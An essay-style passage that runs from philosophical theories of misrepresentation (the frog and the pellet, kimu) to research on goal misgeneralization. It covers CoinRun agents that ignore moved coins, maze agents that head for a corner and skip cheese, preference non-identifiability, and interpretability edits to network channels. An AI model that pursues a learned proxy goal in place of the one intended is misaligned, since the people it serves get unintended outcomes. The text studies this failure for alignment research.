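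Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, that sharpens the disagreement. Kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. The climb keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the liking for red spread only for that reason. If someone plants a red flag among the predators, the kimu will walk up to it. On Millikan's theory, their inner state represents the absence of predators, so they have misperceived. On Neander's theory, they have correctly seen something red, which is what they wanted. Pietroski finds Millikan's verdict implausible because a kimu may never have met a predator and might not recognise one, but Millikan accepts it.

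Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He found that the magnets in the bacteria could equally well have the function of indicating oxygen-poor water or magnetic north. In 1986 he therefore proposed that an animal represents something definite only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. A frog that learned to find flies by their buzz as well as by their looks would have a state that kept indicating flies while the signs changed. A frog with one built-in way of spotting prey would not, so on this view there is no answer to whether the pellet fooled it. Real frogs are less rigid than this second frog. Some Australian frogs learn to avoid toads, though learning what to refuse isn't the same as learning a new sign of flies. The proposal also seems to imply that no innate sense can make a mistake, and Dretske later appears to have stopped requiring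 learning in every case.

Fodor's own solution is to ask which response depends on the other. As Allen describes it, frogs respond to pellets only because they respond to flies, but they would respond to flies even if pellets didn't exist. The signal therefore represents flies, and snapping at a pellet is a mistake. But if flies became paler than their surroundings, the frogs' convexity detectors would hardly respond to them, and the frogs would probably stop snapping at flies while still snapping at pellets. This suggests that the response to flies depends on the response to small dark things.

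Mendelovici's *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012) raises a problem for Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, whose theories explain what a state represents by what it keeps track of. Perhaps nothing is really coloured, in which case our experience of colour is always wrong, and always in the same way. Tracking theories have trouble counting this as error. The objection matters less for evolutionary traps, where the cue used to work and the error is new.

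### If there is no single answer

None of these solutions has won general agreement, according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three philosophers with links to Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, regard the whole project as a failure, though the post itself says the project made important progress.

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, suggests that indeterminacy about what the frog's signal represents may not be a problem. The frog detects small dark things in order to catch flies, and it catches flies in order to get food. Each step helps explain why the signal evolved, and each is a reasonable candidate for what the signal represents.

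The two ends of the chain have different advantages. Suppose a frog snaps 100 times and catches 80 flies and 20 specks of dirt. If the signal means "small dark moving thing", it was true all 100 times, but only 80 of those snaps brought a meal. If it means "food", it was true only 80 times, but the frog got a meal each of those times. The first reading describes what the frog can discriminate, and the second better explains why it snaps. Bergman argues that philosophers disagree because they are looking for different things, and that the signal has both contents.

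Bergman compares this with vagueness. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but it is still useful and clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. Similarly, the frog's signal may represent flies, food or small dark things, but no one thinks it represents distant helicopters. Disagreement alone would be weak evidence for this view, since people also disagree about questions that have answers. It counts for more here because both sides accept the same biological facts, and it's hard to think of a further fact about the frog that would settle the question.

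Allen would let scientists choose the description that suits their purposes. Vervet monkeys and chickens give alarm calls when they see a bird of prey, but only if others of their species are around to hear. Biologists translate the call as "bird of prey" and not as "bird of prey and companion present", because the shorter translation helps them explain the behaviour. No scientific dispute depends on how anyone translates the frog's signal. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, is unconvinced by pragmatic views of content, on which what a state represents depends partly on what we want to explain. Neander thinks that when pressed, these views turn into one of the older positions, such as the view that content is a natural fact or the view that it doesn't exist.

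If Bergman is right, "Did the frog misperceive the pellet?" has no single answer, just as "Is he bald?" sometimes has none. But we can still find out whether the frog can tell pellets from flies, whether it would stop snapping at pellets that made it ill, and which features of a pellet make it snap. Someone who wanted to protect frogs from pellets would need to know these things but wouldn't need a theory of content. Bergman also argues that the indeterminacy need not extend to human beliefs, because people use their beliefs in reasoning.

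### One policy, many possible goals

The frog problem has a mathematical version that doesn't depend on any theory of representation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation still cannot work out what the person wants, and the proof applies equally to a frog.

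They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π.

The planner covers everything between an agent's goals and its actions, including bad habits, poor memory and false beliefs. It therefore also covers perceptual faults, while a faulty goal belongs in the reward function.

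Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. To prove it, they pick a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. So the observer can't rule out any goal from the policy alone.

Suppose a frog snaps at small, dark, moving things and otherwise sits still. Let R be 1 for whatever the frog does in a given situation and 0 for anything else. Here are three ways to split its policy.

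| Planner | Reward function | Why the frog snaps at a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | R | Snapping scores 1 and sitting scores 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −R | Snapping scores −1 and sitting scores 0 |
| Indifferent: follows the same policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | It would snap whatever the reward was |

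A frog's behaviour is consistent with it hating snapping and being perfectly bad at avoiding it, though nobody seriously thinks this is true. The two serious explanations also split the same policy into a goal and a planner. In one, the frog wants food and its planner treats every small, dark, moving thing as food. In the other, the frog wants small, dark, moving things and its planner makes no mistakes. If we assumed that animals are roughly rational, we could rule out all the absurd splits but not these two.

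Watching the frog in more situations wouldn't help. An observer can narrow down a perfectly rational agent's goals by seeing what it does in many environments, but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the whole policy, which can include responses to past events. Rats that stop pressing a lever for food that made them ill seem to be acting on what the food is worth, but an indifferent planner could produce the same change if pressing less after illness were part of the policy.

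The choice of split can have serious consequences for an AI system that tries to serve someone's wishes. The system's regret is the difference between the best result it could have achieved for that person and the result it achieved. Whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

### Why the simplest split may be the wrong one

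Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so the program for a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.

All three splits in the table come close to this minimum, because a programmer who has the policy can build each of them with a few more instructions. If the frog's policy takes 1,000 bits and the instruction "take the highest-scoring action" takes 20, the rational split needs only about 1,020 bits.

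The true split is probably longer, at least for people. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of what these people wanted would have to separate their liking for chocolate from the influence of the digits, and their policy doesn't show which is which. Judgements about what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for their conclusion but state it as a conjecture. They do prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a split from its opposite, because putting a minus sign in front of both parts adds almost nothing to the program. Both the conjecture and the proof assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent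 a language in which the true split is a single character.

A preference for simpler explanations would also bias the choice towards a faulty goal, rather than faulty perception, in almost every trap. Saying that a frog wants food but misperceives pellets requires a definition of food and a rule for mistaking other things for it, whereas saying that it wants small, dark, moving things requires only that one description. The exception would be a case where wanting food also explained much of the animal's other behaviour.

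### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions beyond what they observe and a preference for simple explanations. Researchers can state such assumptions explicitly. For example, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for specific faults in planning, such as short-sightedness, and uses Bayesian inference to estimate an agent's faults and preferences together.

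A made-up example shows how far this could take us with the frog. Suppose that 80 percent of frogs that want food give up on pellets after swallowing ten, while only 10 percent of frogs that want small dark things do. We begin undecided, and our frog goes on snapping. The probability that it wants food falls from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18.

But perhaps frogs that want food can't connect a pellet in the stomach with the thing they saw. Then only 10 percent of them would give up, the same as under the other explanation, and the probability would stay at 0.5. The result depends on what we assume about how frogs learn, which researchers could test separately, for instance by checking whether frogs learn to refuse an insect that tastes bad. Being able to test such assumptions makes joint inference useful in practice, but the inference gives the right answer only if the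 true explanation is among those the researchers considered.

Doubtful cases can help as well. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) is a mathematical study of people who choose between two options without knowing which is right. Suppose that a wasted snap costs a frog 1 unit and a missed fly costs it 4. It should snap whenever the probability of a fly is above

1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

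If the frog were always certain whether it saw a fly or a pellet, its behaviour would fit almost any weighting of the two possible errors, missing a fly and snapping at a pellet. Its choices when it is unsure show where its threshold lies, and so how it weighs those errors. The study finds that greater uncertainty makes preferences easier to identify, and can reveal exact preferences even when people don't decide optimally.

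This adds another explanation of why a frog snaps at a pellet. A frog that thinks there is a one in four chance of a fly should snap, and snapping is reasonable even if it gets a pellet. But to find the threshold, we have to know how likely a fly was, given what the frog could see. We also have to assume that the frog cares about flies, because if it wants small dark things, the probability of a fly makes no difference.

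### What evidence from inside can add

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns policies, so it leaves open what an investigator could learn by looking inside an agent. Two agents with the same policy can work differently. One might look up each response in a fixed list, while the other scores the possible outcomes and picks the best. Finding a list but no scores in the first agent would be good evidence that it is indifferent.

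It's harder to separate the rational split from the anti-rational one in this way. A circuit that stores −R and picks the lowest number behaves exactly like one that stores R and picks the highest. An engineer would probably call the numbers in the first circuit costs and see nothing irrational in the agent. To that extent the two splits differ only in their labels, but an AI system that mistook a person's costs for wishes could do a lot of harm.

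The recordings from the frog's optic nerve are also evidence from inside the animal. They count against the idea that the frog sees that a pellet isn't a fly and snaps anyway, because its eye seems to send the same kind of signal for both. But they fit both Millikan's theory and Neander's, which disagree about what makes a signal represent something.

Evidence from inside the frog's brain could be more useful if the frog used its signal for several purposes. Suppose the signal also made the frog expect a certain taste, and the frog revised that expectation when pellets tasted different. Investigators could then identify a false belief about the pellet and study it separately from whatever made the frog snap. If the signal only triggers the tongue, there is no separate belief to find. Researchers can examine a trained network much more thoroughly than a frog's brain, and change it as they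 like, but they will face the same difficulty wherever a detector in the network only drives a movement.

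## The game agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) designed it for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with obstacles such as lava and moving enemies in between. Only the coin brings a reward. A level ends when the agent takes the coin, hits an obstacle or reaches 1,000 time steps.

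The game later gave AI researchers their first explicit demonstration of goal misgeneralization.

### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They tested the agents on new levels with the coin somewhere else within reach. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

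The agents did sometimes pick up the coin, probably by accident. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agents earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a program that only moves right and jumps at random. Across 50,000 levels with moved coins, the agent got the coin 59.13 percent of the time and the program 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent's small advantage came from avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent.

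Koch and colleagues' agents had no memory and chose each action from a single image, so they could not have remembered passing a coin. But the lack of memory can't fully explain why they ran past it, because Shah and colleagues' agents had a memory and ran past the coin too.

### Why a few levels make a difference

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of levels. With only 2 percent randomized, the share of runs in which the agent reached the end without the coin fell to about a third. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins scattered over just the last fifth of each level found coins anywhere.

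The network can therefore learn to find and pursue coins when training requires it. We still can't tell what the original agents lacked, because the extra levels could have taught them either to recognise a coin in new places or to pursue one they already recognised.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show mathematically how an agent can survive training with the wrong target. Ordinary training tries to maximise the average reward but usually stops slightly short. Suppose that each level is worth between 0 and 1, and that the coin is away from the end in a fraction α of levels. An agent that always runs to the end does as well as possible in all the other levels, so its average is at most α below the best. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best average, it can accept this one whenever

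α ≤ ε.

If the coin is moved in 2 percent of levels, an agent that ignores moved coins would lose at most 0.02 in reward per level on average. The actual loss would be nearer 0.008, since an agent that just runs right hits more than half of the moved coins anyway. Koch and colleagues' result suggests that even a loss this small can change what an agent learns. The theorem shows only that an agent with the wrong target can get through, not that it will.

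Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one. An agent that ignores the coin has the most regret on levels where the coin is away from the end, so training keeps giving it those levels until its behavior changes. They prove that an agent within ε of the best by this standard will also be within ε of the best average reward, however the mix of levels later changes. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods led to goal misgeneralization less often than ordinary training, but did not always prevent it. The approach also requires that designers can generate levels where the coin is away from the end and reward the agent correctly in them.

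The agent may also have learned little from the coin because it already earned its reward by running right. Brown and Young trained some of their maze agents to reach one object and then another. If the two objects shared a feature, such as their colour, the agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. The comparison with the coin is only an analogy, because Brown and Young studied objects rather than directions, and their agents learned about them in separate stages.

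The information was there to be learned, though. Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm compared images from the training levels with unlabelled images from levels with moved coins, and produced two possible rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose one, the researchers trained the agent further on it, and the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. It turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind. The algorithm belongs to a company and is not public, which makes the result harder for others to check.

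### To the wall, or just to the right?

In the training levels, an agent could reach the coin by heading for the end wall or by moving right. The group's longer 2022 paper, by Langosco and colleagues, describes two experiments that help distinguish these possibilities. The experiments use the network's two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the next action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge whether actions turned out better than expected, but the actor doesn't use them when it chooses an action.

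The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels affected the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the maps did not rule out some influence from the coin.

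They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could run through. If the agent had been heading for the wall, it should have stayed there, but in all 114 runs that reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The critic's estimate, however, was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The actor seems to have learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

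An agent that wanted coins and expected them to be further to the right would also run through the wall. The critic's value estimate doesn't respond to the coin, which counts against this explanation, because seeing a coin should raise the estimate if the agent wants one. But the critic and the actor had already diverged at the wall, so the critic is poor evidence of the actor's goal. It is also possible that neither of them recognised the coin.

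### A formal test of whether an agent has a target

Langosco and colleagues use their distinction between agents and devices to define goal misgeneralization formally. They compare two explanations of a policy's paths. One is a mixture of agents, which move towards various goals with some random steps, and the other is a mixture of devices, which follow various fixed rules. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new conditions and, on average, the agent mixture gives its paths a higher probability than the device mixture does.

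If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that a path τ came from an agent is

p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)),

where p_agt and p_dev are the probabilities that the two mixtures give to the path. The researchers calculated this for four kinds of path on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. In the table, "misfit" is the negative logarithm of the probability that a mixture gives to the path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

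| Path | Agent misfit | Device misfit | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second path is like that of an agent running past the coin. Its two misfits differ by 15.9, so the path is about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The device mixture fits the third path better, and the definition correctly classifies that path as a capability failure. The test therefore distinguishes competent pursuit of the wrong place from aimless wandering.

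The score can't distinguish faulty perception from a faulty goal. An agent that wants the real goal but wrongly sees it in its usual place would cross the same squares as the second path and get the same score of 0.9999. The researchers could not have noticed this in their grid, because they generated the paths from exact coordinates and no agent had to perceive anything. Their example of a capability failure in CoinRun was also a perceptual fault, as with the upside-down sphere agent, because they changed the contrast of what the agent saw.

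The scores also depend on what the devices can sense. In this grid, a device could sense only what was in the next square, so it could hardly find its way to a distant one. A device given its own coordinates could reach any square by a fixed rule, and might explain the second path much better. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a sensible range of possible goals is hard, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in complex environments. They did not apply it to CoinRun.

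### Does the agent register the coin?

Langosco and colleagues write that an agent "might not recognize the coin" once it has moved, and an earlier study makes this plausible. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the network of an agent that had learned the ordinary game, with the coin at the end. In one of the early layers, they found separate features that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies. Coins usually raised the critic's estimate of success, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it.

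The network also made perceptual errors. A curved, yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 percent. Another time, the network mistook the agent's own crouching character for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent. Each error lasted a single time step, which was too short to affect what the agent did.

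To check that such features mattered, Hilton and colleagues edited the network to ignore its buzzsaw feature. The share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while its other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, the share was 32.20 percent, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. They did not try the same edit with coins.

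Hilton and colleagues' agent also runs past the coin when the coin is moved, even though it has a coin feature. One obvious explanation is that the feature doesn't respond to a coin in an unfamiliar setting, which would be a perceptual fault. Another is that the feature responds as usual but the rest of the network doesn't use its signal, which would look more like a fault in the goal.

The first explanation is quite possible, because the network had never seen a coin in the left half of its view or without a long wall nearby. When researchers examined an agent in levels with moved coins, they found no feature that responded to coins regardless of their surroundings. Some features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. However, those levels came from a slightly different version of the game than the one the agent had learned, and this difference could itself have disturbed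 its features.

An agent in another of Koch and colleagues' games seems to have had both a faulty goal and faulty perception. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. That looks like a faulty goal, since the agent used keys and chests correctly. But it also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen, apparently mistaking pictures of keys it already owned for keys it could collect.

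### When the agent asked for help

An agent that recognises that a coin is in an odd place might become less sure of what to do. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents could use this uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of each level and a second, the mentor, with moved coins. In 1,000 levels with moved coins, the first agent could ask the mentor for its next action. It did so whenever its certainty about its own action fell below a threshold based on its training levels.

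The mentor's help improved the agent's results even when the agent asked for it very rarely. But the agent asked mostly at the far right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin, and hardly ever when it came across the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because the mentor could then step in earlier.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that at the wall the agent may realise there is no coin. That would be striking evidence that it had wanted one. A more mundane explanation is that the situation was unfamiliar. In training, touching the coin ended the level, so the agent would rarely have been left standing at the wall.

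The researchers then tried a program that looks for unusual images. It worked better on signals from the agent's second-to-last layer than on the raw picture, but even then only about as well as asking at random. It prompted requests throughout the level, with no detectable connection to the coin.

Finally, to see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on levels with moved coins to decide when the mentor should take over. Both did better than the mentor playing alone. One took the screen as input and called the mentor 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the agent's second-to-last layer as input and called the mentor 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. It tended to call the mentor near ledges, where coins often lay. They conclude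 that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all.

This suspicion is reasonable but not yet established. The second controller may have had information about the coin and found ledges easier to use. It also asked less often when the coin was present, which is odd, because if coins often lie on ledges, a controller that looks for ledges should ask more often near coins. So the layer may have carried some trace of the coin.

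Hilton and colleagues' coin feature is compatible with Trinh and colleagues' conclusion because the feature was in an early layer and the controller read a late one. A network might detect the coin and then discard that information before choosing an action. The two studies also used different networks.

If the late layers contain nothing about the coin, that would suggest a perceptual fault only if they do contain information about it in ordinary levels. If they lack it there too, the actor was never using it, and it makes little sense to say that the agent was looking for coins and failed to see one. Researchers could check by training a simple program to read the coin's position from each layer, first in ordinary levels and then in levels with moved coins. If the signal reached the late layers only in ordinary levels, that would suggest a fault in perception. If it reached them in both,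 and artificially strengthening it did not make the agent turn towards the coin, the fault would more likely be in the goal.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extends the work on asking for help with a benchmark in which agents must decide when to hand over control to an expert they did not interact with during training.

### Did the agent learn a goal at all?

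Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, objects that experiments of this kind conclusively show only "behavioral or functional" goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent behaves as if it had the wrong goal, whether or not it has one. Hadshar quotes an interview with Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, who says that such a system may be "just following the wrong heuristic".

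The objection is strong for CoinRun. A rule such as "press right, and jump when something is in the way" would account for most of what the agent does. The disagreement between the actor and the critic also makes it harder to believe that a single learned goal guides both. And an agent that jumps against a wall for the rest of the level looks more like it is following a fixed rule than like it has reached the place it was aiming for.

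Koch et al. and Shah et al. define the failure by behaviour alone, and Hadshar accepts that behaviour may be what matters for safety. A sufficiently capable system that acts as if it had the wrong goal can do the same harm as one that actually has it. Whether an agent has a goal matters more for diagnosis, because an agent that only follows a rule, like the bacteria with magnets, has no target to be mistaken about.

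Researchers could help settle the question by building levels in which the only route to the right-hand end begins by going left. An agent trying to reach the end should take the detour, while one that has only learned to press right would get stuck. The agents would first need practice at going left for some other purpose, so that a lack of skill could not explain a failure.

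## The maze agent that ignores the cheese

The coin experiments don't show whether the agent registers a coin it runs past. Researchers have looked more closely inside a similar agent, which is meant to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes to a piece of cheese. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the top-right corner and then moved it, the agents ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the experiment and checked that their agents still did well when the cheese was in the corner, so a general loss of competence doesn't explain the failures.

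Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a larger square region in that corner. The larger the region, the more often the agents found cheese in the rest of the maze, but location kept influencing them until the region was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the agent whose region was five squares wide. In training, this agent had to reach the corner and then find the cheese among the free squares there, so detecting cheese helped it succeed, whereas the coin agent could succeed without ever detecting a coin.

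### When the mouse goes to the cheese

The agent receives a picture of the whole maze at every step. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner often begin together and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had cheese outside the training region.

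The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. It could do this only by leaving the route to the corner, so it was not reaching the cheese by accident, which is probably how the coin agent collects coins.

A statistical model using three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4 percent of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The greater each distance, the less likely the agent was to reach the cheese. The table shows how well the model did when the researchers left out one distance at a time.

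| Distance left out | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Cheese to corner, in a straight line | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. The team's earlier forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes a mouse that made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but, in another maze, would not go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner.

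Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals, and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues. They also think that the cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close, because straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. An agent that sought the cheese efficiently would consider only the number of steps, since the mouse can't walk through walls. This second finding is less secure, because straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect in three of the 13 agents trained with regions of different sizes, and the opposite effect in one. In all 13, cheese was less attractive the further it was from the corner.

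### Finding the cheese inside the network

The network processes the picture in a series of layers. About halfway through, it has 128 "channels", each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the picture. The 32,768 numbers in these channels are called activations. Mini and colleagues placed the cheese in different parts of the maze and looked for channels whose pattern moved with it. They found 11. In one, channel 55, the activations were positive where the cheese was and mostly negative elsewhere.

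A pattern in the agent's network can track the cheese without affecting what the agent does. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on robot controllers, distinguishes probing from steering. Probing tests whether a network's internal representation contains some information, and steering tests whether changing that representation changes the outcome.

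To find out whether the 11 channels mattered, Mini and colleagues recorded the channels' activations on a second maze, then ran the network on the original maze with the recorded activations in place of the channels' own. If the channels only convey where the cheese is, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if its own cheese had moved.

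Across 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze where the cheese was in a different place changed the most likely action at the decision square 40 percent of the time. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the swap changed that action 11 percent of the time, so the channels probably carry some information besides the cheese's location.

The difference was smaller when the researchers averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes. The change was 1.26 percent when the second maze's cheese was in a random place and 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. Many squares are in corridors where the agent has little to decide, which may have diluted the effect.

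### Redirecting the mouse with one number

Mini and colleagues also set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze, sometimes ignoring the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and tried to send the mouse to each square in turn. They scored each attempt by the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the agent gave to the correct move at each of the n steps on the direct route:

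(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In mazes 13 squares wide, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Even the higher score is modest, since an agent that gave the correct move a probability of 0.695 at every step would complete a ten-step route without a mistake or a pause only about 3 percent of the time. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

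### Does the agent register distant cheese only weakly?

The channels tracked the cheese around the maze, and altering them changed the agent's choices. This is good evidence that the agent registers cheese outside the region where it learned to find it, even though it still often goes to the corner. If the channels had stopped responding when the cheese was outside that region, the fault would have been perceptual. There is no comparable evidence for the coin agent, since researchers have found a coin feature in an early layer of one network but no clear sign of the coin in a late layer of another.

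Halfway through the network, the signal from distant cheese is unlikely to be too weak to affect the agent's choice. The layers up to that point apply the same filters to every part of the picture, so cheese should produce much the same pattern wherever it lies. The forum post adds that information can spread only a limited distance by this stage, so these channels can't respond less just because the mouse is far away.

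The edits provide stronger evidence because Mini and colleagues used the same value, +5.5, wherever they wanted the mouse to go. This made every square easier to reach, but the mouse was still less likely to reach squares far from its usual route to the corner. The signal was equally strong everywhere, so distance must matter later in the network, after these channels.

The researchers also tried strengthening the signal from real cheese. They recorded the activations with and without cheese while the mouse was at its starting square, and called the difference the "cheese vector". In 100 test mazes, subtracting this vector throughout a run made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding it made no difference, as expected if the agent already registered the cheese fully. But if the cheese had produced only a weak signal, the vector would also have been small, and adding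 it might have had little effect.

### What happens later in the network

A forum post from July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, describes channels in the last convolutional layer of the same network, close to its output. The post compares pairs of mazes that differed by one wall, so that the path to the cheese went up in one and right in the other. The total activation of channel 121 was high when the path went up. In large mazes resembling the training ones, a total above 30 at the decision square meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly went up. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95 percent of the time when the total was above 30, but it usually missed the cheese.

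Channel 73 did the same for "right". When its total was high, right led to the cheese in 98 percent of training-like mazes but only 33 percent of the others. In most of the rest, right led to the corner. The author notes that part of this difference may exist because the decision square tends to be closer to the cheese in training-like mazes.

To test whether channel 121 affected the agent's route, the author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent then found the cheese in 52 percent of them, up from 40 percent.

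These late channels make it harder to tell whether the agent's perception or its goal is at fault. The author suggests that the final layers treat a high total in channel 121 as a sign that the path to the cheese leads up. If so, the agent registers the cheese correctly halfway through the network and later forms a false belief about how to reach it. But the channel may simply mean "go up", in which case it would push the mouse towards the corner without any belief about cheese. The two readings nearly always coincided in training. The same problem arises with the frog, whose signal may only trigger its tongue.

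The agent may also be bad at working out long routes to unfamiliar places and fall back on the route it knows best, which would be a partial failure of capability. Researchers could test this by training the agent to reach another object anywhere in the maze, while keeping the cheese in its corner region during training. If the agent then reached the object everywhere but still ignored cheese far from the corner, poor route-finding could not explain this.

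### Is channel 55 a perception or a goal?

Mini and colleagues describe their 11 channels as part of the network's representation of a goal. A commenter on the team's forum post asked why channel 55 was not just the agent's belief about where the cheese is. One reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a location that moves with the cheese, so changing the agent's belief about where the cheese is also redirects its motivation. Another reply described each channel as a "perceptual gate" to a slightly different computation that pursues cheese. For example, editing channel 42 affected the agent in a smaller part of the maze than editing channel 55 did.

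The commenter's reading fits most of the edits better. Subtracting the cheese vector often made the agent behave exactly as if the researchers had hidden the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. An edit that made the agent care less about cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was.

The researchers came closer to editing a goal when they used a "top-right vector". To make it, they altered a maze so that its paths extended further into the top-right corner, and recorded how the activations changed. Adding this change to the network's activations made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. This edit could still be changing the mouse's perception, by making the maze look as if it extends further into the corner.

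These experiments can establish roughly where the fault lies. The agent detects distant cheese, but something in the second half of its network stops it from acting on the signal. A faulty goal is a natural explanation, but a false belief about the route would have the same effect.

### Goals and targets inside other agents

Researchers have since found networks in which an object's location is easier to separate from the agent's plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Eight of its 96 channels mainly represent where the targets, boxes and player are. Others represent the paths the boxes and player will take, which the network builds forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Editing these movement channels changed the agent's action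 in 88 percent of cases. The researchers found similar channels in four more networks.

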